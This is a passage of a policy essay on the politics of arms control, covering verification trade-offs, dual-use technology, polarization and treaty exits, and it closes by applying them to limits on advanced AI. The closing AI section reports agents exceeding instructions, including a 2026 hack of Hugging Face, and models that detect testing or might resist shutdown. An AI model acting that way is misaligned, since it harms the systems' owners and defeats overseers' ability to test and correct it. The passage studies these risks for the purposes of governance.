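*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the same change differently, although Vaynman is an author of both papers. It argues that changes in the rockets mattered more than the satellites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from similar pads, so a photograph could not show which was which. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known pads above ground. In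 the model, either development would raise τ, and both explanations may be right.

Another explanation, unrelated to detection, is that the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of weapons by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, and it objected partly for that reason. Because several things had changed at once, SALT I is weaker evidence for the model than the naval treaties are.

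SALT I also pushed the arms race towards warheads, which satellites could not count. The agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both superpowers went on to add thousands.

### How rare are these agreements?

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Britain and Germany, for example, would have had other reasons to arm in the 1930s even if inspections had revealed nothing.

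Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly one every 17 months, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes demilitarized zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and it does not require the parties to be open enemies. But it covers only written agreements, so it misses any rivals that held back without signing anything. The total shows that states do make arms control agreements, but it gives little information about how many of them bound two equal rivals or how well they worked.

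### Technologies that look harmless

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that how much this complicates arms control depends on two features of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. If they look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors who check one weapon will also see many other things.

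They examined 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period because the technology changed. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: the best prospects | Warships, aircraft, tanks: deals that rely on spies or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

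Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to control by agreement to being among the hardest. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it would notice a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites and failed each time, although they signed agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban might create "an unacceptable risk".

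The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but there are few of them. Inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so states could risk letting them in. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear companies, but the officials raised no wider military objection.

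Vaynman and Volpe sorted the cases themselves, and some of their groups are small, with two cases in the best group and five in the dead zone. The only agreement in the dead zone is the treaty on biological weapons, which they count in favour of their theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. That is reasonable if the theory is about verifiable agreements, but it means the theory does not predict whether states will sign an agreement.

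For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating how states use them instead of whether states have them. They admit that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. This might be acceptable for cyberattacks, but not for a pathogen that could kill billions of people.

Another option is to ban the civilian version too. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers of the 1920s could have made tanks easy to control by banning all motor vehicles, which would have been absurdly expensive. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have imposed a similar ban on national enrichment plants. The loss from such a ban depends on how much people want the civilian version. For mirror bacteria it would be small. Inspectors would still have to find any laboratory making them, but would not have to guess whether its purpose was peaceful or military.

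### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman assume that states bargain over a surplus and want to save money. Maurer argues that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage, by limiting the weapons in which a rival is strong. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. Maurer's point weakens Gray's case more than theirs. Trachtenberg treats the Soviet pursuit of advantage as proof that arms control with Moscow was pointless. But the United States pursued advantage too, and the two countries still reached agreements, which required them only to prefer the same text, not to share the same goals.

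The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would make no real difference but that many would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. This could matter for biology, where innocent and forbidden experiments may look similar.

A more serious problem is that the model only covers deterring a state that calculates correctly. In the first example, a detection chance of 0.27 a round is enough to deter such a state. But suppose a reckless leader cheats anyway and keeps trying. In each round the investment has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and A has about a 25 per cent chance of catching a failed attempt. The leader then has about a 29 per cent chance of getting the weapon before A notices anything. That risk would be tolerable for battleships but far too high for a technology that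 poses an existential threat.

Better detection alone does not solve this. Even if A were certain to notice every failed attempt, the first attempt would still succeed 10 per cent of the time. Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short enough that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can react. This assumption is realistic for a navy, and fairly realistic for a nuclear programme that has to build an enrichment plant first. It may be quite wrong for a technology that a small team could develop between two inspections.

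### What is left of the naivety claim

Rival states can make and keep agreements without trusting each other and without anyone to enforce the terms. The naval powers did so for more than a decade, and the superpowers for longer. Gray is right that hostility makes agreements harder, but hostility does not explain why the same states could limit missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

A narrower version of this argument is much harder to dismiss. Rivals are unlikely to reach a verifiable agreement on a weapon if it resembles civilian technology, might be built at sites full of other secrets, and could be finished quickly by a cheater. They may still sign an agreement that can't be verified, as they did for biological weapons, and then the pessimists' warning about cheating applies in full.

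Governments can change some of these conditions. An international inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would, in theory, avoid the trade-off, but states have good reason to doubt that it would keep their secrets, given the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq. Satellites and other sensors can replace some inspections. Governments can also slow cheating by controlling a scarce material or machine that every builder needs. In the example, if control of materials cut the chance of success from 10 per cent a round to 1 per cent, the reckless leader's chance of finishing unnoticed would fall from about 29 per cent to about 4 per cent, even if A's spies were no better.

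## What nationalism and polarization do to agreements

Even if inspectors could verify compliance with an agreement, nationalism may lead a government to refuse it, and polarization may lead the next government to cancel it. Most research on polarization and treaties is about the United States, and few limits on a powerful technology would work without that country.

### What nationalists object to

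Some governments keep foreign inspectors out because the access needed to verify compliance could also expose military secrets. A nationalist may object even to inspectors who would learn no secrets, because they would be foreigners exercising authority inside the country. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a laboratory abroad. The law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If every member claimed these exemptions, inspections would be much less useful. Still, the United States joined the treaty and destroyed its stockpile in front of international inspectors.

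Inspections that reveal less may satisfy generals who worry about secrets, but not voters who object to inspections on principle. Reciprocal inspections address the voters' objection better. Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, perhaps because each got to inspect the other.

Nationalists also tend to care about relative gains, meaning how much their country gains from a deal compared with its rival. Suppose an agreement would save two rivals $25 billion between them. A government that counts only its own savings will accept any share. A government that counts each dollar its rival saves as a loss of 80 cents will insist on more than about $11.1 billion. If both governments count this way, they can agree only when each gets between about $11.1 billion and $13.9 billion. If each counts a dollar saved by its rival as a full dollar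 lost, no split would be a gain for both.

Real negotiators also disagree about how to measure the shares. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles and the United States with better ones. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, won an amendment calling for equality in the next agreement.

Relative gains should matter less for a technology that endangers everyone, provided that both governments believe in the danger.

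The third obstacle is that leaders can benefit politically from rivalry. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, argues that negotiated limits become impossible when leaders expect a compromise to hurt them more at home than it helps them. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, with midterm elections two weeks away, President Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey but insisted on keeping the agreement secret. Only eight other American officials knew about it. Perkovich adds that recent American administrations have invited China to arms talks on terms they knew it would reject, which helped them win money for new weapons.

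Politicians can gain from rivalry with other countries whether or not their parties are polarized. Myrick's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026) lists defence spending and technological competition with other great powers among the subjects on which American parties still cooperate. A country whose parties have united against a rival can therefore be a worse partner in negotiations with that rival than a divided country would be.

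### Who leaves international organizations

If nationalism regularly destroyed agreements, nationalist governments should be the ones that leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) tested this in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* by searching news archives, and found 488 exits across 534 organizations since 1914. About a fifth of these exits were forced suspensions. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year, and the rate has not been rising.

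Nationalism and populism turned out not to be systematic causes of withdrawal, although they mattered in some cases. Not every political scientist accepts this result. Countries were most likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or when they were losing power relative to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret withdrawal as a last attempt to bargain. Governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave later return.

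They also found that countries were no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement, which is especially encouraging for oversight. But governments choose which organizations to join, so the governments that most dislike enforcement may never have joined the strict ones. The data also cover only organizations with a secretariat and at least three members, so they exclude treaties between two rivals, such as those limiting American and Soviet missiles.

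Rejoining later is also little help if the agreement covers something very dangerous. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. UNESCO can survive these absences, but if a country's withdrawal caused a ban on an existential-scale technology to lapse for five years, the technology might exist by the time the country returned.

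### The two-thirds vote

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. A two-thirds majority was always hard to reach, but it is much harder when the parties vote as blocs. The table shows some of the nuclear treaties that *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, compares.

| Treaty | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
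|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | None | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions (SORT), 2002 | G. W. Bush (Republican) | Unanimous | 100% |
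| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | About a third |

Republican presidents had an easier time with international agreements. According to an old saying, only Nixon, a known anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972, because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism. Kreps and colleagues ask whether doves can also make deals with adversaries, and what they must give up to do so.

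In one model, the president knows whether the rival will comply with a treaty, but most senators don't. A hawkish president would sign only a safe treaty, so the signature reassures the Senate. A dovish president wants to cut military spending anyway and might sign even if the rival were going to cheat. A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a well-informed, hawkish senator.

That senator can ask for something in return, usually more money for weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators know that the president made a concession to get the endorsement, but they can still learn from it. The senator would demand more to support a bad treaty than a good one, so a moderate concession suggests that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

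They tested the idea on two pairs of similar treaties. Nixon got SALT I approved after promising the military a new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway. For SALT II, Carter had to bargain with Senator Sam Nunn over the whole defence budget, and in December 1979 he announced an increase he had resisted for months. He seemed close to winning ratification when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on it.

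SORT passed the Senate easily in 2003, despite having almost no verification of its own. New START set similar limits and had better inspections, but Obama had to promise $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons. Even then, Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had courted longest, opposed it, and Obama had to find another endorser.

Two pairs are a small sample, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan makes SALT II hard to compare with the other treaties. Timing also mattered for New START. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), Obama waited until after the midterm elections, which made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to support him. Still, the evidence suggests that doves can make deals if they are willing to make concessions.

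The payment can undo part of what the treaty achieves. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using the SALT talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more weapons. In the model, polarization raises the premium further, because the other party also gains by denying the president a victory. A president may then prefer to avoid the Senate.

### Promises that last until the next election

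Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, cite several studies which found that presidents now use treaties less because bipartisan majorities are hard to assemble. The alternatives are executive agreements, which a president makes without the Senate's approval, and commitments that aren't legally binding. Both are quicker to make than treaties and easier to cancel.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known example. While Obama was still negotiating, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could reverse any deal Congress had not approved. Obama concluded the deal without Republican support, and President Trump left it in 2018, although Iran was complying. Myrick thinks a less polarized Congress might have produced a deal that both parties supported, but she does not claim that it would have prevented the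 war with Iran.

Partisan disagreement normally helps a negotiator, who can say that the legislature will reject anything weaker. But this works only if the opposition would accept a better deal, because otherwise the other side has no reason to offer more.

Nationalism and polarization can make agreements much less durable. Suppose that each presidential election carries a 30 per cent chance that the winner will leave an agreement. The agreement then has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of surviving all five elections in the next twenty years. If the chance of exit at each election is 5 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 77 per cent. If two countries each have an independent 30 per cent chance of leaving at each of five elections, the chance that both remain is less than 3 per cent.

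Partners notice this risk before anyone leaves. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should comply only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to comply. If each election carries a 30 per cent risk of American withdrawal, the likelihood of American compliance would fall below that threshold after the second election, so a cautious partner might start preparing for the agreement's collapse before then.

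*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) tested how American polarization affects foreigners' views of the United States. In a survey of 2,000 British adults, those prompted to think about polarization were less willing to enter future partnerships with the United States and more sceptical of its leadership, but they did not expect it to break its existing commitments. The study surveyed the public of a close ally, so it can't show how a rival's leaders would judge the United States, though those leaders have less reason to be generous.

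A second survey by Myrick shows why voters may not punish a president for breaking an agreement. Before the 2024 election, 4,000 Americans read about a president's response to a hypothetical foreign crisis. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response when it came from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response when it came from the other party's.

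Kenneth Schultz, who co-wrote the ratification study, argued in a 2017 article that polarization makes it harder to undertake risky initiatives such as treaties, to learn from failures, and to make commitments that outlast a change of government, according to the Niskanen Center's summary. He also worried that it leaves the country more open to foreign interference.

Senate approval requires a two-thirds vote, but it does not fully protect a treaty, because in practice a president can withdraw without the Senate's consent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty passed with only two votes against, and President George W. Bush left it thirty years later without asking the Senate. The courts have never settled whether presidents may do this.

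Agreements also fail for reasons other than polarization. Perkovich observes that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, while Russia has tended to cheat on them. A government that faces no competing party or free press can break its promises quietly. Open withdrawal is usually better for a partner, who at least knows what has happened.

### Can upheaval help?

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political volatility can make arms control more likely. By volatility she means a new leader, a changed cabinet, public unrest or anything else that might change a country's foreign policy. Volatility makes other governments less sure of their beliefs about that country, which can lead to an agreement in two ways.

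Uncertainty about a rival can lead a state to seek an agreement through hedging or risking. In hedging, two states that expect each other to show restraint may not bother with a treaty, but if one becomes less predictable, the other may want a written agreement with some light monitoring, such as exchanging reports. In risking, a state that is sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate until a change in the rival's politics creates some chance that it would comply. A deal may then be worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections.

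Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 6 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring, 5 with light monitoring and 1 with heavy inspection. Light monitoring costs 0.4 and heavy inspection costs 1.5. The table shows the state's expected result.

| Chance that the rival would comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Heavy inspection | Best choice |
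|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.2 | 5.05 | 4.15 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 40% | −3.6 | −1.0 | 0.3 | Heavily inspected agreement |
| 10% | −8.4 | −4.3 | −1.8 | No agreement |

Hedging moves a state from the first row to the second, and risking moves it from the fourth to the third. In the third row, the state still thinks its rival would probably cheat but signs anyway because inspectors would limit the damage.

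Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. In her doctoral dissertation, on which the book builds, both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. As the theory predicts, the kind of monitoring depended on how friendly the two states had been beforehand. Her cases include the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel and the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan.

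The research on volatility and the research on polarization conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different stages of an agreement. Volatility may help states make an agreement, and polarization may still help end it. They also affect a rival's beliefs differently, since an unfamiliar new leader leaves a rival unsure what to expect, whereas one American party's repeated promise to cancel a deal leaves it fairly sure. Uncertainty won't help if a rival expects the next president to withdraw.

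### How the INF Treaty came about

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any city in western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to respond by deploying two types of American missile, the Pershing II and a land-based version of the Tomahawk cruise missile (Ford 2025, *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*). It also offered to negotiate.

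In November 1981 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind this "zero option", wanted the administration to look interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles in place and the United States had none, so hardly anyone expected Moscow to agree. When the first American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out.

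Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, at first refused to sign a separate agreement on these missiles unless Reagan limited his plans for missile defence. Their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 failed over this. Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987, and that summer he agreed to eliminate the missiles.

Neither government was sure what the other would do. Vaynman describes how Reagan's advisers, meeting in his Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections would affect American policy.

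Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could return to the declared bases at short notice for the next ten years. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Americans at the gate measured departing containers and could X-ray part of the contents, which let them tell the two missiles apart without touring the factory.

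Vaynman's theory explains the timing of this agreement better than the trade-off does. Land-based missiles were no easier to inspect in 1987 than in 1983, but the Soviet leadership had changed. The trade-off is the better explanation for the form of the inspections. American officials had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere. When Soviet negotiators signalled that they might accept, the Americans narrowed the demand because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own defence plants and intelligence sites.

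Banning the whole class of missiles also made inspection easier, because any such missile spotted by a satellite would be a violation. A few hidden missiles would have mattered little, since each side still had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

The INF Treaty can't show whether uncertainty led American officials to sign, because a government that starts out sure its rival will cheat becomes more hopeful as it becomes less certain. The officials may have signed simply because they were starting to believe Gorbachev. Cases of hedging are a better test, because in them uncertainty makes a government less hopeful but should still lead to a formal agreement.

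The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, but NATO later backed the accusation. Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, citing Russia's violation and the many missiles of the banned types held by China, which had never joined. The United States had destroyed its old land-based cruise missiles, but it was able to test another sixteen days after withdrawing.

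The treaty survived seven American presidential elections before a new president withdrew from it. If each election had carried a 30 per cent risk of ending the treaty, it would have had only an 8 per cent chance of surviving all seven. A single treaty may have survived by luck, but this is some reason to doubt that the risk was always that high.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Days before it was due to expire in February 2021, the two countries extended it by five years. They had suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

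In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep them, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

New START's terms allowed only one extension, and Russia had already stopped the inspections because of the war, so American polarization did not directly end the treaty. But polarization makes a replacement harder, since any new treaty would again need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Perkovich thinks almost all Republican senators would reject a treaty that Russia or China would accept. If the ratification study is right, a Republican president who wanted such a treaty would have a better chance of changing their minds than a Democratic president would.

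### Leaving the landmine treaty

Five European countries have left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they decided to leave after it invaded Ukraine.

The governments that left wanted to be able to use a cheap defensive weapon that their most dangerous neighbour had never given up. Domestic polarization had almost nothing to do with it. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave by 107 to 0, and Finland's by 157 to 18. These governments also don't generally dislike international rules, which small countries depend on heavily.

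The exits are therefore better evidence of the effects of competition than of nationalism. They also show that a treaty is fragile when the main rival has not joined, even among countries that sincerely supported it. But Norway stayed even though it also borders Russia, and more than 160 countries are still members.

### The World Health Organization and the Pandemic Agreement

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, note that in February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every international organization to which the United States belonged. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 bodies, about half of them part of the UN. That month the United States also completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO).

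The change is smaller for oversight than the number 66 suggests. The country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of those are on the list, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates are not on it. But it includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments merely report their arms purchases and sales, so even the mildest oversight isn't always safe from withdrawal.

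These bodies may also survive without the United States. In a separate study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally cause an organization to end. Losing founding members can hasten its end, but losing economically powerful ones seems to help it survive, often because it reforms or they return.

The Pandemic Agreement shows that countries can reach an agreement without the United States, which had left the negotiations. WHO members adopted it on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland and Israel.

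Fear of losing sovereignty shaped the WHO pandemic agreement. Under one of its articles, nothing in the agreement lets the WHO order countries to change their laws, close borders, require vaccinations or impose lockdowns. The agreement has no inspectors. It calls for countries to prepare for pandemics, share research and make it easier for poorer countries to get medicines.

The hardest question was what countries should get in return for sharing samples of dangerous germs. Under the plan, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during an emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators left the details to an annex, with a target date of May 2026. Members have adopted the main text, but they must also adopt the annex before the agreement can open for signature. The agreement will take effect only after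 60 countries ratify it.

After COVID-19 had divided governments so badly, getting so many of them to agree on anything was an achievement. But they reached agreement largely by leaving out the powers that a system for controlling dangerous laboratories would need.

### How rivals eradicated smallpox

A much more successful health campaign began during the Cold War. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year. Members agreed but provided little money, and the United States was more interested in malaria.

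The WHO began a more intensive campaign in 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine during the two decades after Zhdanov's proposal, and the United States supplied experts, money and a large programme in west and central Africa. Local health workers did most of the work. They learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate everyone around it, which took far less vaccine than immunizing whole populations. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

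The smallpox eradication campaign required very little of either superpower's military. Health workers needed access to villages in Africa and Asia, not to Soviet or American bases. Neither side could gain an advantage by letting the disease continue, and each could take credit at home for helping to end it. Once smallpox was gone, both could stop paying for routine vaccination.

But the cooperation did not extend to biological weapons. While Soviet doctors were helping to eliminate smallpox, the secret Soviet weapons programme was preparing the virus for use in war. The campaign shows that bitter rivals can cooperate on a shared threat for many years, but not that such cooperation leads them to give up a weapon or would expose a secret one.

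### What a nationalistic climate rules out

International ownership of a dangerous technology is not feasible for now, because national governments would have to hand over their most valuable facilities to foreigners. The United States proposed this for dangerous nuclear plants in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. A permanent inspectorate with the right to go anywhere is almost as unlikely, and so is automatic punishment that the great powers cannot veto. Even Reagan's administration backed away from unlimited inspections once they would have applied to American sites.

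Reciprocal inspections at a few agreed places are harder to negotiate than they used to be, but still possible. A nationalist leader can claim them as a victory because the country's own inspectors stand outside the rival's factory. Such an agreement probably requires a hawkish president, or a dovish one willing to make concessions to hawks in return for their support. It also requires a rival whose behaviour has become uncertain enough to be worth testing.

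The same inspections are still possible in a polarized world, but polarization makes them less reliable as a permanent safeguard. Negotiators can limit the damage by controlling things that take a long time to rebuild. A new president could test a cruise missile within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty, but a country that had dismantled its enrichment plants would need years to replace them, which would give the other parties time to respond.

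Nationalism does little harm to agreements to keep a technology away from third countries, such as export controls, and may even help them, because the members keep their advantage. Simple exchanges of information can also survive intense hostility. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack those sites, even though they fought a war in 1999.

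Perkovich also suggests that governments that cannot risk being seen to compromise could secretly agree on matching steps that each can observe, then announce them separately. For example, China might stop producing material for bombs while the United States declared that it had no plans to put medium-range missiles in East Asia. This would involve neither the Senate nor foreign inspectors. But either government could reverse its step at any time, and the method works only for steps the other side can see.

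## Advanced AI as the present test

By December 2026, the best AI models could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

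Several companies want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this doesn't tell them why the model behaves that way. It may have learned a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Testing is of limited help because recent models can often detect that they are being tested. A superintelligent system might harm people without hating them, by using up resources they need. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

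Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. People could also misuse less capable systems, for example to design biological weapons. Superintelligence is therefore a plausible existential threat, but governments would have to decide whether to limit it before anyone had built it.

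### How AI differs from the earlier cases

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Only in related civilian technology | Moderate | None yet | Very large |
| Substitute | An ally's weapons, for many states | Other chemicals | Mirror molecules made without living cells | Existing AI for many jobs, nothing for superintelligence |
| Dual use | Yes, but with few uses | Hardly a concern | No army has asked for it | Yes, with uses almost everywhere |
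| Main owners | Governments | Companies | Nobody yet | Companies |
| Ease of copying | Hard | Easy for a chemical company | Would copy itself | Costly to train, almost free to copy |
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Specialist skills | Advanced chips |

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, but some leading AI companies have no business except AI. They would find it easier to accept a limit that let them keep selling their existing models. However, a government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance will not see an older model as a substitute.

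AI also belongs in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" of technologies that are hardest to control by agreement. The same model can help a hospital or a missile designer, and both armies and businesses use AI widely.

Chips make oversight of advanced AI more feasible. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could therefore control the chips instead of the software, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have controlled uranium from the mine onwards. They would have to act before training finished, because a finished model is a file, and once someone has published or stolen it, nobody can reliably get all the copies back.

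Chip production may not stay concentrated among a few suppliers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy while it builds its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, the few suppliers will remain important for some time, but an agreement that depends on them would be easier to set up now than in ten years.

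### What a binding limit would involve

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want states to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. The draft has four main parts:

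- **Training.** States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- **Existing chips.** Governments would find the chips through sales records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying, and gather them in monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
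- **New chips.** Authorities would track them from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them elsewhere.
- **Research.** States would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

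A rough calculation shows why the draft also limits groups of chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the banned level in about four years. One small group is therefore not much of a threat, but a hundred hidden groups could reach the banned level in two weeks if they could work together efficiently. They would cost perhaps $50 million in all, which a large company or most governments could afford.

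The research limits exist because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years a run at the legal limit would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computation today. A fixed threshold would then permit models far more capable than the ones it was meant to prevent. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

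A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't make others stop, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore press other countries to join, offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions, and would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues are open about how coercive this could become.

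### What inspectors could check

Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. A limit on training would therefore need an agreement that requires openness from both sides, which raises the transparency–security trade-off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check on each other when both have the resources to cheat effectively.

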